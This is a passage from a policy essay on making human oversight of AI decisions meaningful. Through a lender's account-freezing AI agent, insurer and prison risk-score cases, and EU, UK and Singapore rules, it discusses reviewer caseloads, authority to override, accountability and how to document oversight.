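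Caps are also expensive. The lender would have to pay four people instead of one, and a rigid ratio for robotaxis could multiply the number of assistants by more than eight. If the extra cost keeps a safe system off the road, a cap could cause harm. Cost is a good argument against a ratio that ignores how much work the systems create, but a much weaker one against a limit based on measured review times, because an employer that can't afford enough reviewers to meet that limit can't provide the oversight it claims to.

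Setting the limit too low also has risks. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation through boredom and complacency as well as through overload. In Bogg and Birrell's study, supervisors with only three vehicles tended to micromanage them, mistaking normal driving for a problem and taking over unnecessarily. A monitoring role may therefore need a minimum workload as well as a maximum, and the right number has to come from a trial that counts both unnecessary interventions and missed errors.

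The lender's employee makes a decision every few minutes, so she is less likely to get bored than someone watching a dashboard on which nothing happens. Still, 90 similar cases a day are monotonous. May Mobility requires its robotaxi assistants to take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. The lender could break up the employee's day by having her alternate between reviewing freezes and speaking to customers. If only 40 cases come in on a quiet day, it should let her spend longer on each one or do other useful work, rather than cut staff until the queue fills up again.

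## Giving overseers authority and deciding what they answer for

With 90 freezes to check a day instead of 300, the lender's employee has time to spot a wrongful one, but she may still approve it. Refusing might require a supervisor's permission, or a report that takes longer than the check. Refusals might count against her at her next appraisal, or a manager might reinstate the freezes she refused.

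Such costs can change her decisions a great deal. Suppose she bears a personal cost A if she approves a freeze that turns out to be wrongful, and a personal cost R if she refuses one and a thief then empties the account. If she considers only her own interests, she will refuse when the probability that the freeze is wrongful is greater than:

R ÷ (A + R)

If R and A are equal, she refuses whenever she thinks the freeze is more likely wrong than right. If R is nine times A, she refuses only when she is more than 90% sure the freeze is wrong, so she will freeze the account of a customer she believes is 80% likely to be innocent. The chemotherapy experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues gives some reason to expect R to be larger than A, because American participants thought less of a doctor's choice of dose when it went against the AI's advice.

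### UnitedHealth's reported 1% target

The American health insurer UnitedHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict to project how long patients will need rehabilitation. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the health news outlet STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projection. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide".

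For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee who added one day because a patient needed it would miss the target. If it applied to an average, the employee could give one patient extra days only by shortening another's stay. Employees could disagree with the algorithm, but not often if they wanted to meet their target.

Former patients and their heirs sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. These concern the company's promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

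In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents from its internal AI Review Board and documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the employees who recommend care after a hospital stay (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court considered this material relevant but did not find that anyone had put pressure on employees. It left for later whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, which UnitedHealth denies. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase is consistent with pressure on employees, but it does not show why they denied more claims.

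The case was still far from a verdict in the summer of 2026. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). In August, the plaintiffs opposed the company's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026)).

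### Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per claim

The allegations against another insurer, Cigna, concern how little time its doctors spent reviewing claims. Cigna's PxDx process compares the billed procedure with the patient's diagnosis. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used it to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each.

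Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. ProPublica and the plaintiffs' law firm concluded that nobody could work that fast without confirming the algorithm's decisions in bulk. Customers who appealed won about 80% of the time, which suggests many mistakes, though the error rate among all denials was probably lower because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

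Cigna calls the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna promised to have physicians judge medical necessity, then denied claims in batches without evaluating each patient's case. If the plaintiffs are right, the doctors had the authority to approve any of these claims, but the process gave them no reason to open one.

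In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the lawsuit against Cigna to continue. He found that none of the plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denial of benefits, but he let them try again (Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025)). He also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had not evaluated their cases. Courthouse News points out that a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible.

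By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. They and Cigna proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to finish written arguments about a class action in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit about PxDx is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet established how long Cigna's doctors spent on a claim or whether they were free to spend longer.

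### Override rates in Spanish risk scoring

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks including the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Employees enter information about the prisoner, the tool produces a risk level, and an employee called a validator confirms the assessment. Singh and Castillo (2026) explain in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that the levels support staff evaluations that judges consider when they decide on parole.

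Employees may change the risk level that RisCanvi assigns, but they rarely do. A Catalan official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* said the validators' decision matches the algorithm's result in at least 95% of cases. According to a count by the newspaper La Vanguardia, cited in the magazine Telos, employees contradicted RisCanvi in 3.2% of 89,638 uses.

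Overseers who rarely override a tool may have good reasons to agree with it, so a low override rate does not prove that they are failing. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), participants, including professionals who work with such a tool, predicted reoffending more accurately with an algorithm's help.

Rare overrides don't show that the tool is nearly always right either. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, found that RisCanvi's full assessment had given a low or medium rating to 72% of the prisoners who later reoffended violently. But employees could not have known which prisoners would reoffend.

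For *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, Alemán Aróstegui (2023) interviewed employees at two Catalan prisons and officials who run the system. All the professionals on the prison teams said the result sometimes differs from their own view of a prisoner, but most said that usually nobody changes it. Some didn't think it mattered enough, and others saw no reason to change a score if they had entered the information correctly. They also complained about a lack of time. The official manual does not list grounds for changing a risk level or explain how. Officials told her that professional judgement should always take priority, and one said employees correct the scores less often than they should.

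The override rate also leaves out disagreement that staff express by changing the inputs. Two employees told Alemán Aróstegui that people sometimes word the information they enter to make a particular result for a risk factor more likely. One validator said she first looks for something to change in the inputs, and changes the risk level directly only if that fails. An organisation that makes overrides difficult may therefore get false data as well as fewer overrides.

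Employees can also be overruled after making a recommendation. Pedrosa (2025) studied the Catalan prison boards that rule on proposals from staff teams, but did not examine the algorithm. In 2023 the boards changed 13.1% of proposals about how strictly to hold a prisoner, and nine in ten changes made conditions harsher. He cautions that some of these changes may be formalities. If they are real, an employee who lowers a prisoner's risk level has less chance of affecting the outcome than one who raises it.

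Police use VioGén, another Spanish system, to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers may raise the level of risk but not lower it, according to *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), which draws on a 2022 audit by the organisation Eticas. They have changed about 5% of the levels and must write an additional report when they do. The restriction may be sensible, because wrongly lowering the level could leave a woman without protection. But it would be unfair to blame an officer for failing to lower a level that was obviously too high.

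Martínez Cristóbal argues that an employee who contradicts such a system has to justify the decision alone and takes the blame if it goes wrong, while one who follows it can attribute a mistake to the procedure. This is the case in which R is much larger than A. His article is a legal and sociological analysis and doesn't measure how often officials are blamed this way, but employees who merely expect to be blamed this way already have a reason to follow the system.

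### Making it safe to override

The lender should let its employee refuse any freeze without asking permission, and the refusal should take effect at once. She also needs a way to stop the agent entirely, for example when it suddenly proposes to freeze every customer who has bought a train ticket. The lender might let her pause it for an hour on her own and require a manager to decide whether to restart it. The manager would then have to justify restarting the agent, and the employee wouldn't have to prove beforehand that she was right to stop it.

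Aviation has a similar arrangement. Under US federal regulations, the pilot in command may break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires, and must send a written report afterwards if the regulator asks for one. A pilot who had to get approval first might run out of time.

If a refusal requires a ten-minute report on top of the four-minute check, five refusals take an extra 50 minutes, in which she could check 12 ordinary cases. The lender could replace the report with a short list of reasons and ask for details only in a sample of cases. If it needs the full report, it should count each refusal as 3.5 units towards the daily limit of 90.

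The lender also has to protect her when a reasonable refusal turns out badly. It should not set a target for how often she agrees with the agent, or discipline her for a refusal that the evidence on her screen supported. It doesn't have to protect someone who refuses freezes without opening the cases, or who refuses one to help a friend. If she refuses too many justified freezes, the lender can start by checking her training and the information on her screen.

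Managers may sometimes need to reverse her decision. A manager who does so should give a reason, tell the employee, and answer for the freeze. If managers reverse most of her refusals, either she is making poor decisions or she has no authority in practice. Someone outside the team could review those cases to find out which.

Finally, an overseer needs a way to refuse an unworkable load. In Texas, a nurse who believes that an assignment would make her violate her duty to patients can invoke "safe harbor" and ask a committee of her peers to review it. If she does so in good faith and at the right time, the law protects her from retaliation by her employer and from losing her licence over the assignment. She can often keep caring for the patients during the review, so her objection need not leave them without a nurse.

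The lender's employee could similarly report that the queue has become too long to check properly. The manager would then have to bring in help, switch to the safe default or accept responsibility in writing for the cases the employee can't check. An employee who worries about seeming slow may never report the problem, so the software that stops assigning cases when she reaches her limit should also alert the manager.

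### What the overseer should answer for

Management accountants face a similar problem when they evaluate a factory manager whose profits have fallen because the price of steel rose. Under their controllability principle, an organisation should evaluate managers only on what they can control. For the lender's employee, this would rule out judging her on the number of wrongful freezes the agent proposes, or on errors that her screen doesn't show.

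The principle is a good starting point, but few results are entirely within or outside a person's control. The employee influences how many wrongful freezes get through, but so do the agent, the workload and luck. The economist Bengt Holmström offered a more precise test in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). He considered an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries and must therefore base pay on what they can observe. Under his informativeness principle, a measure is worth using if it adds information about the worker's effort to what the other measures already provide.

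This principle can justify judging an employee partly by something she does not control, such as how many errors her colleagues catch. If all four reviewers miss the same kind of error, her own miss is weak evidence of carelessness. The principle can also exclude something she partly controls, such as the harm that follows a case she checked. If reliable records already show exactly how carefully she checked it, the harm adds no information about her effort.

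We can measure how informative a missed error is with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a careless overseer would miss the error divided by the probability that a careful one would. Suppose that before the error we thought there was a 20% chance that this overseer was careless:

| | Errors are hard to catch | Errors are easy to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Careful overseers miss | 95% | 10% |
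| Careless overseers miss | 97% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.02 | 7 |
| Chance that the overseer was careless, after one miss | 20.3% | 63.6% |

In the first role, the missed error is almost no evidence of how carefully the overseer worked. It would take more than 90 independent misses in a row in that role to match the evidence of carelessness from a single miss in the second. Even after a miss in the second role, there is a 36% chance that the overseer was careful, so the lender should look at what she did before reaching a conclusion.

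Holmström's theory shows what this means for rewards and penalties. In a simple version, where the worker is either careful or careless and the employer wants to encourage care at the lowest cost, the best pay w(x) after a result x satisfies:

1 / u′(w(x)) = λ + μ × (1 − P(x | careless) / P(x | careful))

Here u′ is the value to the worker of a little more money. It falls as pay rises, so the left side is larger when pay is higher. The constants λ and μ are positive and depend on the job. After a missed error, the bracket is −0.02 in the first role and −6 in the second. The employer should therefore cut pay very little in the first role, because a penalty would fall on careful and careless workers almost equally.

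In the first role, a caught error is stronger evidence about the overseer's care than a missed one. A careful overseer catches 5% of errors and a careless one 3%, so the careful overseer is 1.67 times as likely to catch a given error. If the lender had to run such a role, it would have more reason to praise the occasional catch than to punish a miss.

The likelihood ratio depends on how the lender designs the work. Suppose the employee had 300 cases a day, checked 120 properly, caught 90% of the wrongful freezes among those, and approved the other 180 unread. She would have missed 64% of all wrongful freezes despite working as hard as she could. Someone who approved everything would have missed all of them, so the ratio is 1.6. With 90 cases a day, a careful employee might miss 10%, which would raise the ratio to 10. A lender that wants to hold its employee accountable for missed errors therefore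 first has to give her the capacity to catch them.

The lender can write down in advance who answers for what:

| What happened | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The employee approved a freeze without opening the case, although she was within her limit | The employee |
| She saw clear evidence of an error, had the authority to refuse and approved the freeze anyway | The employee |
| Her screen did not show the information that would have revealed the error | Whoever designed or approved the screen |
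| She reported an overload and her manager told her to keep going | The manager |
| She refused a freeze for good reasons and a thief emptied the account | The lender |

These are duties within the organisation. They don't settle who owes the customer compensation, which is a question of legal liability.

### Does less blame make overseers less attentive?

One objection is that an employee who expects no blame for missed errors will stop looking for them. Holmström's own theory supports it, because a worker paid the same whatever happens has no financial reason to make an effort.

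There is also experimental evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants could miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, or follow a wrong instruction even though other information contradicted it. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

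This is a good reason not to exempt overseers from accountability altogether. But participants in the experiment had information that could reveal the aid's mistakes, so being more careful could help them. Accountability can't improve an overseer's performance in the same way if they lack the time or evidence to check for mistakes.

It may also work less well on professionals. In an earlier study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no difference to their performance. The instruction may have added little because experienced pilots already took their responsibility seriously. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but this correlation does not show that an employer could create that feeling.

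It also matters whether people answer for how they did the work, which is called process accountability, or for how it turned out. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. That audience also has to care about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement. People who know what the audience wants to hear may simply agree with it, so a manager who openly prefers the agent's recommendations is a poor choice to review the employee's decisions.

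Process accountability also has a weakness, because employees can follow every step of a procedure without thinking. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports a later experiment that gives some support to this concern. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning process, and the gap grew over time. Combining the two also produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone.

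Forecasters answer many questions and eventually learn whether they were right, so their results provide much more information than a single accident. The lender can get similar information by seeding errors. Of 100 seeded errors, a careful employee who misses 10% should catch about 90 and a careless one who misses 70% should catch about 30, a difference too large to be luck. In the role where nearly everyone misses nearly everything, the careful employee would be expected to catch five and the careless one three, so the careless one could easily catch more by chance.

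The lender should therefore hold its employee responsible for following a reasonable process in each case, and use her results over many comparable cases to check whether that process works. Each week, she might have to explain a small random sample of her decisions, including approvals, to an experienced investigator who doesn't yet know whether they were right. If she follows the process and still misses most of the seeded errors, the lender needs to change the process or the role.

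## Documenting an overseer's capacity to intervene

Suppose a customer complains in October that a lender wrongly froze their account in March. The employee who approved the freeze has reviewed more than 10,000 cases since then and is unlikely to remember this one. Anyone asking whether she could have caught the error must rely on what the lender recorded at the time. If the lender kept only her name, the date and the word "approved", nobody can tell whether she had four minutes or ten seconds to read the account history.

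*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to document that oversight occurred, but not details such as what the clinician saw or which version of the model made the recommendation.

### What an outsider must be able to check

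A regulator, a judge or a customer's lawyer should be able to learn from the record what the overseer saw, how long she had to decide, what she could change, whether her overrides worked and who set her workload.

An employee overseeing a lender's AI agent often sees less than the lender knows. For example, a customer's message to a branch may never reach the employee's screen. Saving an image of every screen would be expensive and would copy a lot of private data. The lender can instead save the versions of the screen layout and the agent, along with a list of the items that loaded, so that it can rebuild the screen later.

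To show how long an overseer had to review each case, a lender needs to record when the case arrived, when she opened it and when she decided, along with how many others were waiting. It should also save her account permissions from the day of the decision to show what she could change, because her job description may mention powers she never had in the software.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists confirming that a human can take control of the system at any time as one method of verifying oversight. A single test before launch can't show that this remained true, so the log should include every attempted override and what happened to the account afterwards. If it includes only successful overrides, an employee whose refusal timed out will appear never to have tried.

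When organisations document an overseer's capacity to intervene, they are most likely to leave out who set the workload. The overseer may then be the only person named in the file.

Legal scholar Isabella Banks argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026) that people's capacity to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. The essay is theoretical and does not measure this effect, but the lender can easily also record whether the employee could reach an experienced investigator during her shift and how long an answer usually took.

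### A design file, a running log and a periodic retest

Before anyone uses the system, the lender should complete a design file that describes the overseer's role and the test results. It should then keep a running log of what happens in each case and a record of periodic retests that show whether the overseer can still do the job. It needs all three because even a perfect log of 300 approvals a day doesn't show that 300 is too many, and the workload may have doubled since the design file was written.

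Gaube and colleagues offer a template for the design file that covers the task, the AI system, the overseers' skills and authority, and the steps by which they monitor and intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, completing the template revealed that each of two designated overseers might leave responsibility to the other, a problem that an organisation can still fix if it finds it before launch. The template also has room for constraints such as limited resources, where the lender should enter measured times rather than a phrase like "adequate staffing".

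Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 of the AI Act, *Human oversight guideline* (2025). It recommends logging both the action the system proposed and the one the human finally took. It also recommends testing overseers with deliberate errors, but only in a test environment, because an error in the live system could cause real harm. The lender's seeded-error trial uses the live queue, so the file should show that the software blocked every seeded freeze. If the lender can't guarantee that the software will block them all, it should run the trial on a copy of the system.

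A retest is due on a fixed date and after any important change. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists guiding questions for complying with the AI Act, including how a company reassesses and redocuments oversight when the model, the data or the user interface changes. Even a small interface change can invalidate the old test results, for example if employees start reading a new summary screen instead of the account history.

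### A sample record for the account freezes

The entries below are invented. They describe a pilot in which one employee handled all 300 cases a day and properly checked about 120 of them.

| Design file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Approve or refuse each freeze before it takes effect |
| Information on screen | Flagged payments, 12 months of account history, the agent's summary and log |
| Information missing | Messages the customer sent to her branch |
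| What the employee can do | Refuse any freeze; pause the agent for an hour |
| What she can't change | The number of cases; the agent's settings |
| Time needed per case | 240 seconds, from timed trials |
| Time available per case | 96 seconds |
| Override test | 94 of 100 dummy accounts stayed open after a refusal and six went on "precautionary hold"; 100 of 100 stayed open after a repair |
| Seeded errors caught | 36 of 100 (95% confidence interval 27% to 46%); the lower end must reach 80% |
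| Result | The role fails at 300 cases a day |
| Who set the workload | Head of operations |
| Who accepted the failure | Chief operating officer, on 9 February, until three more reviewers start on 23 March; the head of fraud objected in writing |
| Protection until then | The agent may hold only the suspicious payment, not freeze the account |

The entry accepting the risk names one person, a reason and an end date. If it said only "Management accepted the residual risk", an outsider would have nobody to question, and without an end date a temporary exception could last for years. The file also includes the objection, so a later reader knows the chief operating officer had heard the case against going ahead.

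Three entries from the running log on one day of the pilot might look like this:

| Case | Others waiting | Time spent | History opened | Decision | Payment next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 38 | 3 min 50 s | Yes | Refused the hold | Released |
| 118 | 40 | 9 s | No | Approved the hold | Held |
| 119 | 39 | 4 min 20 s | Yes | Refused the hold | Held; a manager reversed the refusal and gave a reason |

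The queue and the design file show that the workload left time for only two cases in five, so the lender should have expected decisions like the one in case 118, which looks careless on its own. Case 119 shows why the log must record what happens to the payment as well as what the employee clicks. The employee tried to release the payment, and the manager is now accountable for the hold.

After the new reviewers arrive, the lender repeats the trial:

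| Retest | One employee, February | Four employees, April |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per employee per day | 300 | 75 |
| Seeded errors caught | 36 of 100 (27% to 46%) | 91 of 100 (84% to 95%) |
| Sound freezes or holds refused | 2% | 3% |
| Result | Fail | Pass |
| Next test | After staffing changes | October, or earlier if the agent, screen or team changes |

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 mainly concerns how the developer, which the Act calls the provider, builds a high-risk system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The developer can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Annex IV also requires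 the developer to include an assessment of the necessary oversight measures in its technical documentation, although smaller companies may use a simplified form.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious enough risk, and tell workers and their representatives before introducing it at work. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires.

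Six months is short for an oversight log. In the example at the start of this section, the customer complained after seven months, so a lender that kept logs only for the minimum period might already have deleted the evidence. But data protection law limits how long the lender can keep personal data, so it should base the retention period on how late complaints usually arrive.

Neither article mentions how many cases an overseer may handle or how long each should take. A regulator could argue that someone with 96 seconds for a four-minute check lacks the "necessary support" or can't oversee the system "effectively", but the deployer could point out that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources. A company could therefore document everything the two articles list without recording that its overseer has too little time to check each case.

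These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
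| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

The exemption for existing systems gives private companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant changes afterwards. The Omnibus did not change Articles 14 and 26, but it softened the separate duty on AI literacy, which no longer obliges companies to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose competent overseers.

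The lender's agent may fall outside these rules. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Data protection law is therefore likely to matter more for the account freezes.

### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each decision. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

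The EU's Court of Justice considered a related way around the rule in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It did not specify how often a bank would have to follow the score for this to apply. By analogy, if the lender's employee approves nearly everything the agent proposes, a court might treat the proposal as the decision, and the lender would want evidence that she reached her own view.

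In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, and noted that their qualifications were unclear. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about how the automated decisions worked. A company that says a human made a decision may have to prove what that human did, which is a practical reason to keep a capacity record.

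The United Kingdom changed its version of these rules on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explains the test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). Under this guidance, the human should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the result, and understand the system's logic and limits. The organisation should record how the human was involved.

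The human reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. An employee who reads 120 cases and approves 180 unread is meaningfully involved in at most 120 of the 300 decisions. The review must also come before the lender applies the decision to the customer. If the agent freezes accounts immediately and an employee reviews them an hour later, the freezes are solely automated, even if she reverses many of them. The ICO uses a bank account freeze for suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant enough for the rules to apply.

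The guidance may still change, since the ICO's (2026) consultation on it closed only on 29 May. The regulator evidently expects to find problems, because its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

A company that can't provide meaningful human involvement can sometimes keep using the system. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, British employers can either make the human's involvement meaningful or accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards. These include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender has the same choice if its overseer can't be meaningfully involved at 300 cases a day.

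### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore published voluntary guidance on AI agents on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and updated it on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The framework's four parts cover limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and end users' responsibilities.

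The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that organisations should divide responsibilities among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and set outside companies' responsibilities by contract. They should also choose checkpoints at which a human must approve an agent's action, monitor agents in real time and carry out regular audits. This goes beyond Articles 14 and 26 in one useful respect, because an organisation that follows it has to state what its decision makers, as well as its overseers, are accountable for.

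Computer Weekly reports that IMDA recommends approval checkpoints to protect against automation bias. But people can over-trust an agent at a checkpoint as easily as anywhere else, so the audits have to show whether reviewers catch problems there. Mayer Brown also reports that each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or a human user. This makes actions easier to trace. If the lender ties all its agents to the employee who reviews freezes, though, her name will appear beside everything they do, so the record should also name whoever assigned her that many agents.

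### Why compliance is hard to prove

Langer and colleagues, whose comparison of checklists and trials shaped the lender's test, doubt that either method can settle whether oversight complies with the law. Auditors could keep adding items to a checklist, from an overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift, without knowing when it is complete. Some items, such as an overseer's awareness of automation bias, are states of mind that an auditor can't observe directly.

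To count errors in a trial, researchers need to know the right answers, which is hard for a requirement such as fairness because it has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. A single trial also seldom shows which design works best, so Langer and colleagues expect that good standards may need to draw on analyses of many studies. Small companies can rarely afford that work, and uncertainty about the rules may discourage them from using AI at all.

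Better guidance may help, but companies can't rely on software as a substitute for it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that only four of the compliance tools it examined covered the Act's article on record-keeping. The study also cites earlier work arguing that compliance depends on auditable processes and evidence rather than one-off declarations.

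The lender can at least make its claim narrow enough to check. An auditor can test "In April, four employees caught 91 of 100 seeded errors while each reviewing 75 cases a day" by repeating the trial, whereas "Our oversight is effective" is almost impossible to verify. The result is weak evidence of how well employees catch kinds of error that the lender did not seed, so the file should list those kinds.

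### How oversight records go wrong

A signature does not prove that the signer reviewed anything. A decision that takes less time than reading the evidence, such as a nine-second approval of a long agent log, is a warning sign. The lender could ask for a written reason, but an employee can write one without reviewing the evidence. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by 404 Media that contractors paid to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the work. The lender should therefore also record which documents the employee opened. The weekly review of a sample of her decisions helps too, because a conversation about why a payment looked suspicious is harder to fake than a written reason.

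Average review times can hide the hours in which nobody had time to check. Suppose an employee needs four minutes per case and reviews 75 cases in six hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each. If 35 of them arrived in the first hour, when customers' wages came in, and she had to clear them before the next hour, she had only 1.7 minutes for each of those and 7.5 minutes for each of the other 40. The median would be about 7.5 minutes, well above the average, even though 47% of cases got less than half the necessary time.

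One sign of this problem is that employees miss more seeded errors at certain times of day. The lender should report the hourly share of cases that received too little time, and limit assignments to 15 an hour as well as 90 a day. Employees can still meet a time threshold by leaving a case open while they do something else, so the lender also needs the seeded-error results.

Logs create a different problem when managers use them to discipline the overseer. An employee who expects managers to use every pause against her will keep clicking instead of stopping to think, which makes the log less reliable evidence of how the role works. The lender should worry if log extracts start appearing in appraisals, if managers open the logs only after complaints, or if reports of overload stop while the queue keeps growing.

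American aviation offers a model for limiting such use. Airlines can run approved programmes that analyse recorded flight data for safety, and the regulator generally can't use that data to penalise pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The lender could similarly restrict the detailed log to the people who test the role, and give managers only team results. If the lender suspects misconduct, someone outside the team could decide whether to open an individual's log, and would have to read it together with the design file. The employee should be able to see her own entries and add comments, such as "screen froze twice before this decision".

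The most serious misuse is writing the documents to protect the company. Langer and colleagues warn that when an audit relies on explanations written after the fact, a company can justify almost any arrangement as the best possible one. Easily spotted signs include a file dated after the first complaint, a series of tests with no failures, and an instruction to "review every case carefully" without stating how many cases. Another sign is a form in which the employee accepts responsibility for all approvals but nobody accepts responsibility for the workload.

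To prevent this, the lender should fix the pass marks before each trial, store dated copies that nobody can edit, and keep failed results. The overseer should write part of the file herself, because she knows which information arrives late and which button doesn't work. An internal auditor who doesn't report to the head of operations should receive a copy. Outsiders also need a way to get the record, since a company may refuse to share it, as the robotaxi companies did when Senator Markey asked about their assistants.

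A company's lawyers may object that writing down "the role fails at 300 cases a day" would help anyone who sues. The risk is real, and it may tempt managers to skip the trial. Its size depends on the liability rules, but keeping no records is also risky. Uber lost partly because it couldn't show what its reviewers had done. The lender can limit the risk by acting on the result quickly. A record of a failed test, a six-week exception with extra protection for customers, and a successful retest is much easier to defend than a record of the same failure followed by two more years at 300 cases a day.

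## Placing legal liability on those who design the role

Whether the lender repairs a role that has failed its test depends partly on who pays when a wrongful freeze harms a customer. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and has a reason to take the precaution when it costs less.

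### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Suppose wrongful freezes cause an expected $1,000,000 of harm a year. If the overseer makes more effort, the harm falls by $50,000. If the lender gives her a smaller caseload, it falls by $400,000, but the lender has to spend $200,000 on extra staff. The overseer can't hire anyone, so making her liable produces only the extra effort:
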